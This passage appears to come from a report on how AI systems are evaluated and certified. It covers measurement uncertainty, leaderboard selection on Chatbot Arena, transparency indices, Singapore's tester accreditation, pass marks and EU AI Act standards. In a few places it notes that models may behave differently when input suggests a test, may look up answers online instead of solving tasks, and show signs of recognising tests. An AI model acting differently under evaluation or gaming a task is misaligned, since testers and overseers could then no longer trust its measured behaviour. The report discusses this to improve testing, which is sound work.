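- reporting uncertainty from both random outputs and the choice of questions;
- considering results for individual questions as well as the average;
- limiting the claims to what the test supports.

The draft describes releasing full transcripts as an emerging practice. The network's guidance adds details another tester would need, such as the hosting provider, the exact version of the testing code and the grader's logs.

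The Princeton researchers object that the draft treats repeated runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, and want NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement. They used five runs per task in their study of 14 models. Suppose two agents each complete 70% of a company's tasks. If one always fails on the same 30%, the company can give those tasks to people, but if the other fails on different tasks each time, the company has to check everything. A single run can't distinguish the two agents. This is a strong argument for repeated runs when testing agents that will act without supervision, but for a broad comparison of chatbots, a tester with a small budget may learn more from extra questions.

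A tester who reports both kinds of uncertainty can still miss the largest source of it. According to the draft, the statistical analysis may leave out factors such as prompt format, which made the institutes' reading scores differ in the pilot.

### Methods from measurement science

Laboratories that measure cholesterol or the strength of steel have dealt with similar disagreements for decades. They use three main tools from metrology, the science of measurement: comparisons between laboratories, uncertainty budgets and reference materials.

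In a comparison between laboratories, each one measures the same material by the same written method. The organisers then calculate repeatability, which is the spread of results within one laboratory, and reproducibility, which also includes differences between laboratories:

reproducibility variance = repeatability variance + variance between laboratories

The 2024 pilot was an informal comparison of this kind. Three institutes are too few to estimate the spread between testers precisely, but on the reading test their results clearly differed by more than their margins of error.

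| Test | Standard deviation between institutes | Standard errors the institutes reported |
|---|---|---|
| Maths, with Singapore's first score | 3.4 points | 0.5 to 0.6 points |
| Maths, with Singapore's corrected score | 0.9 points | 0.5 to 0.6 points |
| Reading comprehension | 4.7 points | 0.3 to 0.4 points |

Organisers of such comparisons settle the method first. After the pilot, the institutes also discussed registering their methods in advance and agreeing how to report negative results.

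An uncertainty budget lists every known source of error, estimates the size of each and combines them. If the sources are independent, the total is the square root of the sum of their squares. A budget for a chatbot test might be:

| Source | Standard uncertainty |
|---|---|
| Choice of questions | 1.0 point |
| Random outputs | 0.5 points |
| Prompt wording | 3.0 points |
| Hosting and hardware | 0.5 points |
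| Scoring | 1.0 point |
| Total | 3.4 points |

The tester could estimate the figure for prompts by writing ten reasonable prompts and calculating the standard deviation of the scores. The budget also shows where more work would help. Eliminating the uncertainty from the choice of questions would reduce the total only from 3.4 to 3.2 points, so the tester should work on the prompts first.

Laboratories check their equipment by measuring a reference material, which is a sample with a known property, such as blood serum with a certified cholesterol level. For AI, one version could be a file of saved model answers with agreed marks. Every tester would run the file through their scoring software, and a parsing fault like Singapore's would show up before the real test. Testers could check the rest of their set-up by running a frozen copy of a downloadable model with an expected score and margin.

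Several groups want to bring these methods to AI. Stuff, a technology magazine, reported in 2025 that AI researchers and metrologists had proposed a measurement science for AI, because benchmark scores are a poor guide to how systems perform in real use. *Characterising and Testing the Trustworthiness of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Adel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025), from Britain's national measurement institute, treats evaluating uncertainty as a basic part of testing almost any AI system. According to Princeton University, NIST's draft also draws on the agency's general guide to expressing measurement uncertainty.

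Much of this work is at an early stage. In a report on its ARIA pilot, NIST says it is still developing a way to carry measurement uncertainty through to a final score. NIST also has an online collection of AI measurement methods, but it doesn't endorse or validate them. A newer NIST programme, AITE, tests models on previously unseen data (PYMNTS, *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*). Withholding the data helps prevent contamination, but it doesn't show how closely independent testers would agree.

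The comparison with cholesterol is imperfect. Cholesterol is a defined substance, and chemists can check a routine test against a more accurate method. No such method exists for "reasoning", which different benchmarks define differently. Some qualities also depend on the user. Adel and colleagues point out that one clinician may find an explanation sound while another finds it unacceptable.

Reference materials also have to stay the same. A company can change or withdraw a hosted model, and even a frozen model may behave differently on other hardware. Contamination can make public test questions easier for later models. Unlike blood serum, language models can also respond to the test itself. The network's guidance warns that a model may behave differently when the input suggests a test, or may find the answers online instead of solving the task. Comparisons between laboratories and uncertainty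 budgets are still possible, and would improve on a single score with a margin of error for the choice of questions.

### Comparable settings or best performance

The simplest way to make testers agree is to fix every setting, but a fixed prompt may suit one model better than another. Suppose two models get these scores:

| | Standard prompt | Best prompt found for that model |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 85% |
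| Model B | 75% | 80% |

Model B performs better than model A under standard settings, but worse if a developer takes the time to configure model A. The pilot had a similar problem. The US tested Llama in 14 languages with worked examples of reasoning written in English. The prompts followed the same pattern in every language, but the examples may have helped the model less when it answered in Yoruba or Swahili.

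Members of the network agree that the settings should depend on the purpose of the test. *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, a summary from the UK's AI Security Institute, says that a test might measure either the best performance a tester can obtain or performance in expected real-world use. Under the network's later guidance, testers should always score competing models in the same way, but they may need different prompts to find out what each model can do.

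Underestimating a model matters most when a low score would reassure people. When a tester checks whether a model can break into computer networks, a poor prompt could make a dangerous model look harmless, but an attacker would keep trying other prompts.

Tuned scores depend on the tester's effort. A company that spends a month refining prompts for its own model and an afternoon on a competitor's will probably get a comparison that favours its own. Tuning can also exploit quirks of the particular questions. To prevent this, the network suggests using a handful of questions for exploration, 70–80% for tuning and the remaining 20–30% only for the final score. On a benchmark of 200 questions, that would leave about 50 for the final score, and the standard error for a model that scores 80% would be 5.7 percentage points instead of 2.8. The network describes the split as a rule of thumb, and a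 tester with few questions may do better to tune on a different benchmark of the same kind.

A tester can use both approaches by publishing two scores for each model, one with common settings and one after an equal amount of tuning, such as trying 20 prompts per model. A company that will write and refine its own prompts should give more weight to the second score. If a company's employees will type their own questions into the chatbot, scores from ordinary prompts are a better guide, and the company also needs to know how much those scores vary from prompt to prompt.

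## Who runs the test and what they must disclose

Whoever runs a test chooses the prompts, the number of runs and which results to publish. The tester is often the company selling the system, which has the most to lose from a bad score. An outside firm paid by the company can also run the test, as can a public body such as a regulator or a national laboratory.

### What each tester can see and stands to gain

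| Tester | What it can usually see | What it stands to gain |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Outputs, training data, model internals and all earlier results | Sales and an early release, but also a warning about faults before customers find them |
| A firm that the developer pays | Whatever the contract allows, sometimes only outputs | The fee and more work from the same client |
| A public body | Often only outputs; more if the developer agrees or the law requires it | No sales, but it may want to use the system or keep the developer's cooperation |

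Developers know the most about their systems and have to test them anyway to find faults. But outsiders can't tell whether a published score came from the only test or the best of 20. A paid tester has a reputation to protect, but a client who dislikes its report can hire someone more lenient next time. Public bodies can also have an interest in the result. The National Physical Laboratory tested the police's face recognition software for the Home Office, which wants the police to use such software.

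The access a tester needs depends on the claim. To check that a detector catches 98% of AI-written essays, outputs are enough. Other questions need more:

| Access | What the tester can check with it |
|---|---|
| Outputs | Error rates, gaps between groups, decisions that change with a name |
| Training data | Whether the test questions were in the data, and which groups have few examples |
| Model internals | Explanations based on gradients, and whether they change when the tester randomises the weights |
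| Records and staff interviews | Results the company didn't publish, and how it decided to release the system |

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, report that developers of the most capable models usually grant non-public access through individual contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees. The developer can heavily influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and whether it is published. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. Level 1 corresponds to the best current practice. At level 2, which they want the leading developers to reach soon, auditors see more non-public information and rely less on the company's statements. Levels 3 and 4 aren't yet feasible, and only at level 4 could auditors rule out serious deception by the company.

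Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose financial ties, work under standard terms and wait before taking a job with a company they have audited, to protect their independence. The group also wants alternatives to having the audited company pay for the audit. Several of its members work for organisations that test or insure AI systems and could benefit from more auditing, but the proposals on payment and job moves would also restrict auditors.

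### Private entries on a public ranking

A company can run every test correctly and still mislead people by publishing only the best result. The best-documented example concerns Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The operator, later called LMArena and now Arena, converts the votes into scores:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) / 400))

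A lead of 100 points means that a model wins about 64% of its contests against the other.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed records of about two million contests and 243 models. It found that some companies had entered several unreleased versions of a model under false names, seen the scores and released the version they preferred. The other scores stayed private. In the month before it released Llama 4, Meta had 27 such versions on the main ranking, or 43 counting the ranking for models that read images. Google had ten. The researchers found none from academic laboratories.

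Entering many versions raises the best score even if all the versions are equally good, because chance pushes some of them up. Suppose each score has a standard error of 10 points:

| Equally good versions entered | How far the best score exceeds the true one, on average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 points |
| 10 | 15 points |
| 27 | 20 points |
| 50 | 22 points |

Singh and colleagues tried this on the real ranking by entering two identical copies of a small model. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. They then entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, and nine models ranked between those.

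Their simulation is less convincing. The paper's summary of it gives a gain of about 100 points from ten versions, but the main text gives about 50 points from 20. The researchers also have a stake in the matter, since many work for Cohere, whose models compete on the site. They began investigating because visitors seemed to see Cohere's model too rarely. They disclose both facts in the paper.

### The operator's reply

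Arena denied favouring anyone. It said its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any company could enter as many versions as the site had room for, and that large companies entered more because they developed more. It estimated that choosing the best score added about 11 points after 50 entries and 3,000 votes, and said this gain would shrink to zero as new votes came in.

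The estimate of 11 points is plausible. With 3,000 votes, a score has a standard error of roughly six points, so the highest score among 50 identical models would be about 14 points too high. Arena was also right that the simulated gain depended on how much variation the researchers assumed.

Arena's objection to the experiment with identical copies is weaker. It pointed out that the two scores' margins of error overlap, so the difference could be due to chance. This is true, but a company that publishes only its best score is exploiting such chance differences. New votes eventually correct the score, though journalists and customers may notice it most in the first few days. In its first public response, Arena had stressed that it published a score only for the model a company released. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, complained that this did not address the paper's point.

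The two sides also disagree about what a gain means when the versions really differ. Suppose a company enters ten versions whose true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, and each measured score has a standard error of 10 points. The best version will score about 22 points above the average of the ten. About half of that gap is luck and will disappear, and the rest is real. Arena regards the real half as a benefit, since the site helped the company find its best model.

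However, that version may be the best only at pleasing the site's visitors. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of the site's data in a model's training data from 0% to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a set of similar questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the model improved little on other tasks. Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses a model grader instead of human votes. The experiment therefore shows that a company can train for this style of question, but not how far its model would climb in the live ranking.

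Under a policy LMArena adopted in May 2025, if a company tests more than ten versions at once, its released model's score is labelled "provisional" until it has 2,000 new votes. Singh and colleagues had asked for more, including a public limit, such as three versions at a time, and permanent publication of every score. A company can still test ten versions without getting the label, and the table suggests that testing ten gives roughly three-quarters of the gain from testing 27.

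The owner of a system can report selectively when it decides what to publish, as with the hiring audits that few New York employers posted. A tester can prevent this by registering each test before running it and publishing every result. Reporting only the number of attempts would still help, because readers could then discount the best score.

### Held-back test questions

Another safeguard is to withhold the test questions from the developer until the test. This reduces contamination and stops the developer from tuning its prompts to the questions.

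Test questions may not stay secret for long if the model runs on the developer's computers, because the tester has to send the questions there. Singh and colleagues note that companies hosting their own models receive every prompt that Chatbot Arena's visitors send to those models. A tester can ask the company to delete the questions, but running a copy of the model on the tester's own computers is safer. NIST does this with the face recognition software that developers submit.

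A developer can also learn from the scores alone. Suppose a hidden test has 400 questions, and a developer submits 20 versions of a model that would each get 80% of such questions right but make different mistakes. The standard error of each score is two percentage points, so the highest of the 20 scores will be nearly 84% on average. The tester can limit the number of attempts, or use one hidden set for feedback and another for the final score.

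When test questions are secret, outsiders can't check whether they are fair or whether the answer key is right. The tester can let an independent reviewer see the questions and publish old ones after replacing them. LMArena uses new questions from visitors instead of a fixed set, but nobody can then repeat exactly the same test. Hiding the questions also doesn't guarantee that a model will behave normally, because some models show signs of recognising tests, as OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reports.

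### How a process check turns documents into a yes or no

Outsiders who can't run a test themselves depend on what the company discloses, and a reviewer can test the disclosure too. This works like a process check. Suppose the stated practice is "the company compares error rates for women and men before each release". The reviewer takes four steps:

1. Decide what evidence is enough, such as a dated report with both error rates for the current version.
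2. Ask for the document or search for it.
3. Compare the document with the requirement.
4. Record "yes" or "no", with the reason and the name of the document.

A policy promising to "consider fairness" would get a "no". A report on last year's version would also get a "no", but only if the reviewer had specified the version in the first step. Otherwise, two reviewers could read the same report and reach different answers.

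A "yes" like those in AI Verify's sample report doesn't show how good the result was, so a buyer relying on it should ask to see the document itself.

### What model cards contain

The usual place for disclosures is a model card, a short document that a developer publishes with a model. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the format in 2019. A card in their format describes:

- the model, its version and its developer;
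- the intended uses and the uses to avoid;
- the groups of people and the conditions that may affect performance;
- the metrics and decision thresholds;
- the test data and the training data;
- the results, broken down by group;
- ethical considerations and known limitations.

For a face recognition system, the results could include the false positive rate for Black women at the recommended threshold. A buyer given only an overall accuracy figure would then know to ask for that rate. System cards, which AI companies publish for their main language models, are usually much longer and concentrate on safety tests.

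Developers write their own model cards and can leave parts out. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, found that six of 13 companies, including Google and OpenAI, did not sufficiently disclose basic facts such as their main model's size and architecture. Many of the companies publish a model card or technical report, and 12 of the 13 published results on their model's abilities, but only two released the code and prompts that another tester would need to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how much of the test data was also in the training data.

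Fairness and explainability have particularly large gaps. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, leading models rarely come with results on responsible AI benchmarks, and nobody has the standardised data needed to track progress in these two areas.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Wan and colleagues' index scores companies on how much they disclose about their main model. Companies get one point for each of 100 yes/no indicators they meet. Of these indicators, 34 cover the resources used to build the model, such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model itself and 36 cover its use. Each has a definition, an example and notes on what a company must disclose to get the point.

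The researchers asked 23 companies for reports on their practices and received seven. They compiled reports on six other companies from public sources, with help from an AI agent. Two team members then scored each indicator separately and agreed in 89.4% of the 1,300 cases, which gives a kappa of roughly 0.75 after correcting for chance agreement. They settled the other cases by discussion, then sent each company its scores and let it correct the record or disclose more.

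| Company | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| IBM | 95 |
| Writer | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | 66 |
| Anthropic | 46 |
| Google | 41 |
| Amazon | 39 |
| OpenAI | 35 |
| Midjourney and xAI | 14 each |

The average was 41. (The paper also gives Anthropic's score as 43, but only 46 is consistent with this average.) Companies were most secretive about training data. On average, they earned 15% of the points for describing its size, contents and availability, compared with 69% for explaining what customers may use the model for.

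The index gives buyers a specific list of missing facts, and it has led some companies to publish information for the first time. But the scores partly reflect how much effort went into gathering the information. The exchange with companies raised scores by almost ten points on average, and by 19 for AI21 Labs. Companies that submitted their own reports averaged about 54, and the others about 25. This may be because more open companies were more willing to take part, but the researchers could also have missed facts that a company's own staff would have found.

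The average had been 58 in 2024, so Wan and colleagues conclude that transparency got worse. This comparison is weak because only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and the researchers deliberately made some of the others stricter. The group of companies also changed, and only half as many submitted reports. The facts that companies stopped disclosing are better evidence. AI21 Labs, for instance, published its computing and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

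A developer can earn a point without disclosing the fact it covers. If it rents computers and doesn't know how much energy they used, it can earn the energy point by saying so and naming the supplier. All points count equally, so a buyer who cares about bias should read the individual answers instead of comparing totals.

A disclosure may also be false. The scorers judge whether it is specific enough, not whether it is true. IBM said its model had cost about $10 million to build. If the real cost had been $20 million, IBM would still have scored 95. Wan and colleagues say that outsiders would find this cost very hard to estimate, but an auditor with access to IBM's accounts could check it. To check a disclosed error rate, somebody has to rerun the technical test.

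### Singapore's accreditation of testers

A bank that hires a tester may not know enough to judge the tester's work. Accreditation is meant to help by formally recognising that a testing organisation is competent within a stated scope. In May 2026, Singapore's government announced an accreditation scheme for AI testers, which the AI Verify Foundation runs. Chee reports that the first five firms received accreditation on 14 October: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan.

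The scheme is for firms that test generative AI applications as a service, not for those that only sell testing software. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, it assesses five things:

- technical competence, by comparing the firm's testing services with guidance such as IMDA's starter kit for applications built on language models;
- good standing, including a relevant track record and a commitment to do business in Singapore;
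- financial sustainability;
- operational readiness and capacity;
- whether the firm can do what it says it does.

Accreditation is free and lasts 12 months, after which the firm must apply for renewal. The short period suits a field where a method can go out of date within a year.

The foundation also says that an accredited firm's assessment doesn't cover newly emerging risks, differences between the tested set-up and the one in use, or risks from connecting the application to other companies' systems. The assessment applies only to the agreed scope at the time of the test. If a firm tests a bank's chatbot in March and the bank lets the chatbot make payments in April, the March assessment doesn't cover payments, and the bank remains responsible for deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

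The five published criteria cover competence and business readiness, but not independence from the client. Yet in remarks the foundation published from an event in May, a representative of the testing firm Asenion said that accreditation would let firms prove their independence. The foundation's own roles could also conflict, because it wants the testing market to grow and may introduce accredited firms to customers, but it also has to reject firms that aren't good enough. It charges no fees, so it at least doesn't earn money from each approval.

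Some of the firms' work comes through the foundation's Global AI Assurance Sandbox, the successor to its 2025 pilot. Sandbox projects last up to three months, and by May 2026 the programme had supported tests of 30 applications. Each project ends in a published case study or report, according to the OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026), but taking part doesn't bring regulatory approval. A case study can describe the method without giving the scores, as Resaro's account of the Singapore Airlines assistant did.

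### Laboratory accreditation and management certificates

ISO/IEC 17025 is the international standard for laboratories that test things such as drinking water or steel. A national accreditation body assesses a laboratory against it and lists the tests the laboratory is competent to perform. The laboratory must manage threats to its impartiality, show that its methods work, evaluate measurement uncertainty and monitor the quality of its results, including, where possible, by comparing them with other laboratories' results. Its reports must state that the results relate only to the items tested.

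A laboratory that followed these rules would have to deal with a client's influence and look for differences like those between the institutes that tested Llama. Singapore's scheme is easier to set up because it relies on guidance instead of established methods, of which AI has few. ISO/IEC 17025 is stricter, but a laboratory can meet it with a narrow test. Accreditation for measuring accuracy on English essays would not show that the laboratory could find bias in a hiring tool.

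ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for how an organisation manages AI. A certified company has a policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses the risks and effects of its systems, and reviews whether its procedures work. The certifier examines records and interviews staff, but doesn't have to run the company's models.

| Scheme | Who gets it | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's programme | A firm that tests AI applications | The firm is competent in the services assessed | Whether a particular application is safe |
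| ISO/IEC 17025 | A laboratory | The laboratory can perform the listed tests properly | Whether those tests suit the buyer's purpose |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation that develops or uses AI | The organisation has a system for managing AI | How accurate, explainable or fair its models are |

UKAS, Britain's national accreditation body, assesses certifiers against ISO/IEC 17021-1, and in 2025 it watched some of them at work in the UK, the US, China and India. BSI, the British standards body, was the first certifier that UKAS accredited for ISO/IEC 42001, and it is also accredited by RvA, the Dutch equivalent of UKAS, according to ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA to deliver certification* (2025).

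UKAS checks the certifier, and the certifier checks the company's management, so a company can advertise a certificate from an accredited certifier even if none of the three has tested its model. A company whose hiring tool selects women half as often as men could still get the certificate if it had recorded the risk, put someone in charge of it and followed its own procedure for deciding what to do. A buyer who wants to know about the tool itself should ask for the test report, the version tested and the name of the tester.

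## Deciding what score counts as a pass

A tester can establish that a chatbot answers 93% of questions correctly, but someone has to decide whether 93% is good enough. IMDA's January 2026 starter kit for applications built on language models does not set one pass mark for every use, because a medical diagnosis tool needs to be more accurate than a chatbot for general enquiries. Each organisation sets its own pass mark, and the kit describes several ways to do so.

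### Zero tolerance

For some kinds of failure, a system passes only if testing finds none. IMDA calls this pass mark a "hard gate" and applies it to illegal content, such as terrorist material, and to high-stakes topics, such as self-harm.

A hard gate that allows no failures is stricter in a longer test. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to 1% of prompts about self-harm, it has a 90% chance of getting through ten prompts without a failure, but only a 5% chance of getting through 300. A pass mark of "zero failures" is therefore incomplete without the number of prompts.

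IMDA tells developers to fix known failures and retest until none remain. A developer could pass the retest by blocking only the exact prompts that failed, so it should include new prompts of the same kind. IMDA accepts that a passing application may still, in rare cases, produce the content it was tested for.

Regulations can also set a minimum score. IMDA gives the example of a rule that fraud detection systems must be at least 95% accurate. A system that never flags anything would meet this rule if no more than 5% of cases were fraudulent.

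### Comparison with people, rivals and earlier versions

Where no absolute figure suggests itself, IMDA recommends comparing the application with something else. Each comparison has a weakness.

| Compared with | Pass mark | How a poor system could still pass |
|---|---|---|
| People who did the work before | At least as good as they were | The people did the work badly |
| Similar products | At least average | All the products are poor |
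| The model underneath the application | At least as safe | The model was never safe enough for this use |
| The previous version | At least as safe | Each version is slightly worse, but the test is too small to detect it |

"At least as good" also needs a definition. Suppose staff answer 276 of 300 questions correctly (92%) and a chatbot answers 279 of another 300 (93%). The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from the chatbot being about three points worse to five points better. The chatbot passes if it only needs the higher score, but fails if the tester must rule out that it is worse. The tester can settle this beforehand by choosing a margin, such as no more than two points worse, and using enough questions to tell whether the chatbot falls within it.

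A margin can let scores fall gradually when a company compares each version only with the previous one. If the company accepts a loss of one point per release, the score can fall ten points over ten releases. Also comparing every release with the same early version would expose the decline.

For a new kind of application with nothing to compare it to, IMDA suggests testing a small sample first and basing the pass mark on the result. This is its weakest suggestion, because a sample score of 82% shows what the system can currently do but not how low a score its users can safely tolerate.

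### The 95% default in Litmus

Litmus is a testing service that GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, built for other public agencies. It has 1,600 prompts designed to provoke unsafe, embarrassing or inappropriate answers from a chatbot, in categories such as security, specialised advice and political content. The default pass mark is 95% safe responses, and agencies can change it.

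IMDA explains that most users are well-meaning, that the test should also cover moderately sophisticated attackers, and that no application can resist every creative attack. These are good reasons to tolerate some failures, but they would support 93% or 97% as well as 95%. The 95% figure also doesn't mean that 5% of citizens would get an unsafe answer, because ordinary users rarely write prompts like those in the test.

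The 95% pass mark alone would allow 80 unsafe answers to 1,600 prompts, and all 80 could be harmful medical advice. Litmus therefore adds hard gates, under which a single failure of the most serious kinds, such as harmful specialised advice or an answer that could mislead citizens, requires investigation and a fix whatever the overall score.

Near the pass mark, the result depends partly on luck, especially in a short test:

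| Chatbot's true rate of safe answers | Chance of scoring at least 95% on 100 prompts | Chance on 1,600 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 94% | 44% | 5% |
| 95% | 62% | 53% |
| 96% | 79% | 98% |

A developer whose chatbot is slightly too unsafe could take the short test twice, with different prompts each time, and have a 69% chance of passing at least once. A stricter rule would require the lower end of the 95% confidence interval to reach 95%. To pass, the chatbot could then give at most 62 unsafe answers to 1,600 prompts, and none to 100. This would give developers a reason to run longer tests.

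### Fixing the mark before the test

IMDA wants organisations to set their pass marks before testing, but it allows them to change the marks afterwards. A team can raise the mark if the harm turns out to be worse than expected, or lower it with a proper justification, such as a safeguard added later in the process.

The second exception is reasonable but easy to abuse, because a team that has just failed a test has a strong incentive to claim that a safeguard justifies a lower pass mark. If a bank lowers the mark because an employee will check each answer, it should test how many of the system's mistakes the employee catches. Readers can judge the change if the report gives the old mark, the score, the new mark and the reason.

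Setting a pass mark for bias is harder because IMDA lists no common benchmark for bias in decisions, so a company has no published scores to base one on. IMDA suggests choosing the parity metric based partly on whether a person reviews the output. An employer that wants to find good candidates could compare true positive rates if a recruiter checks the tool's recommendations, and positive predictive values if nobody does. Equal positive predictive values don't ensure that recommendations closely match candidates' suitability, although IMDA says they do. A tool whose recommendations are right 40% of the time for both women and men would satisfy the metric. An employer therefore needs two pass marks, one for the maximum gap between the groups and one for the minimum value in each group.

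### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act makes some of these choices legal duties for "high-risk" systems. These include many systems for hiring, credit scoring, education and law enforcement, as well as safety components of regulated products such as machinery. Most of the duties fall on the provider, which is usually the company that develops and sells the system. The organisation that uses it is the deployer.

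Article 10 requires providers to use training and test data that are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. They must also take appropriate steps to detect, prevent and reduce biases that could endanger people, harm their fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination.

Article 13, on transparency, requires the provider's instructions to enable deployers to interpret the output and use it properly. The instructions must describe the accuracy that deployers can expect, any known circumstances that could affect it and, where appropriate, how the system performs for particular groups. The Act's requirements for explanations are weaker. Providers must describe the system's ability to supply information that helps to explain its output, but only "where applicable", and Article 13 doesn't mention testing whether that information is faithful.

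Under Article 15 of the EU AI Act, a high-risk system must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and the provider must declare both the level and the metric in the instructions. A seller of CV-screening software could no longer just write "98% accurate" in them. It would also have to name the metric, so that a deployer or regulator could measure the same thing.

None of these articles sets a numerical pass mark. Article 9 instead requires providers to test against metrics and pass marks that they have defined in advance and that suit the system's purpose. Under the Act, as under IMDA's approach, the company therefore sets its own pass mark before the test.

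The 2026 amendments may make bias easier to measure. The Act already let providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to find and correct bias. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, extends this permission to deployers and to other AI systems. A bank that buys a credit model could process such data to check the model's error rates among its own customers. It would still need to obtain the data, and could process it only where strictly necessary and with strict safeguards.

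### When providers assess themselves

Under Article 43 of the EU AI Act, providers of most systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, including hiring and credit, assess their own systems. They check their quality management and technical documents against the Act and sign a declaration. No outsider has to repeat the tests before the system goes on sale, although the authorities can investigate later.

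The main exception on the list is biometrics, such as software that identifies faces in a crowd. A provider may assess such a system itself only if it has fully applied harmonised standards, or substitute specifications from the European Commission. Otherwise the provider needs a notified body, an outside assessor that a national authority has approved. AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, goes through the existing assessment for that product, which often involves an outside assessor too.

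### How a standard gains legal force

The Act's requirements are broad, and standards are supposed to supply the detail. The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, to write standards in ten areas, including data quality, transparency, accuracy and robustness. The Commission checks each finished standard against the Act and can then cite it in the EU's Official Journal. Companies that follow a cited standard get a presumption of conformity, which shifts the burden of proof from the provider to the authorities.

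Following a standard is voluntary, and the presumption covers only the legal requirements that the standard deals with. An authority can still rebut the presumption, so the Commission slightly overstated its effect when it said, in a reply published by the European Ombudsman, that manufacturers who rely on cited standards are "automatically deemed compliant".

The Commission found that the international management standard, ISO/IEC 42001, doesn't match the quality management system the Act requires, so it requested a new standard.

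### Standards and dates in December 2026

That new standard, EN 18286, is the first to support the Act, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). Digital Policy Alert, a regulation tracker, records that CEN-CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026 and that it took legal effect on 14 October, when the Official Journal published the decision citing it. Later that month, European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated timeline, described the other standards as still under development.

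The table uses a July 2026 list, updated for the October citation, from *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026) on Luxembourg's standards portal, Portail Qualité. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft European standard.

| Document | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Published and cited |
| prEN 18283 | Managing bias | Draft |
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of datasets | Draft |
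| prEN 18229, parts 1 to 3 | Logging, transparency and human oversight | Drafts |
| prEN 18281 | Measuring the accuracy of computer vision | Draft |
| ISO/IEC 23282 | Measuring the accuracy of language processing | Under development |

The only standard with legal force therefore covers how a provider organises its work. A provider can follow it without its system reaching any particular score, and still has no cited standard for measuring accuracy or bias.

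The standards were originally due in April 2025. The Council of the EU gives the extended deadline as August 2026, and most of the standards missed that too. These delays were one reason for the Digital Omnibus, which the National Law Review reports came into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the rules for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The rules for AI in regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028.

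The new dates may still be tight. EN 18286 was cited three months after it was adopted. At that pace, a bias standard adopted in June 2027 would gain legal force in September, less than three months before employers' screening tools have to comply. If the standards for biometrics aren't ready by then, providers of face recognition will need a notified body.

Standards for the general-purpose models used in chatbots are further behind. By October 2026, the Commission had not yet requested any. It points companies to a code of practice, which carries no presumption of conformity.

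### International test standards and the Appia Foundation

Standards for testing itself are also in progress. ISO's *Artificial intelligence* (TS 42119-2, 2025) explains how to choose tests according to a system's risks and how to document them. For example, a tester who worries that customers' behaviour will change can check how well the model performs on newer data. Three further parts deal with verification and validation, red teaming, and generative systems that take text prompts and return text. The last should be the most useful for chatbots. The contents list of TS 42119-2 has no section on pass marks, and NIST's face recognition tables don't include pass marks.

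In June 2026, the Linux Foundation (2026), which hosts open-source software projects, announced the Appia Foundation, whose members include Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mastercard and Siemens. Appia plans to publish free specifications that turn international standards into criteria an assessor can check. It divides the specifications into modules, so that a company assesses only the parts relevant to its role and passes the evidence on to its customers. A firm that builds a recruitment chatbot on OpenAI's model could then reuse OpenAI's evidence about the model instead of reassessing it.

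Reusing evidence would save a lot of work, but it is safe only for claims that stay true in the finished product. Evidence about how a developer documented its training data carries over well, but a low rate of biased answers may not, because the recruitment firm adds its own instructions and documents. The announcement promises testing criteria and evaluation guidelines but doesn't mention pass marks. If Appia later sets any, some of its members will be setting pass marks for their own products.

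### Whether technical committees should set limits for bias

The draft bias standard raises the question of whether a committee should set a numerical limit, such as a maximum gap of five percentage points between two groups' error rates.

A fixed limit would make products comparable. Without one, one seller of hiring software can allow a gap of three points and another a gap of 15, and both can call their gap acceptable. A limit would also take the decision away from the company that gains most from a generous limit, and it would help small companies that can't afford lawyers to interpret "appropriate". *Standardised bias?* (Davis and Schmidt, 2025) acknowledges that legal certainty is one of the main benefits of standards. The American four-fifths rule shows that a number can prompt scrutiny without deciding whether anyone broke the law.

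Davis and Schmidt doubt that standards bodies can settle such questions. What counts as bias depends heavily on context, so a standard may be too vague to help or too rigid to suit every system. They also question whether bodies with mainly technical expertise have the legitimacy to decide questions that lawmakers left open.

ISO defines bias as a "systematic difference in treatment" of certain objects, people or groups compared with others. By that definition, a lender that charges unreliable borrowers more is biased, so a committee must decide which differences are wrong before it can set a pass score. The summary in StandICT.eu's *prEN 18283 AI Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias* says the draft covers bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". This leaves at least part of the decision with the companies.

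A committee would also have to choose a parity metric and decide whether to limit the difference or the ratio between groups. If false positive rates could differ by up to five percentage points, a fraud detector that flags 1% of innocent people in one group and 5% in another would pass, although innocent people in the second group are five times as likely to be flagged. A detector with rates of 40% and 46% would fail. A limit on the ratio could reverse both results.

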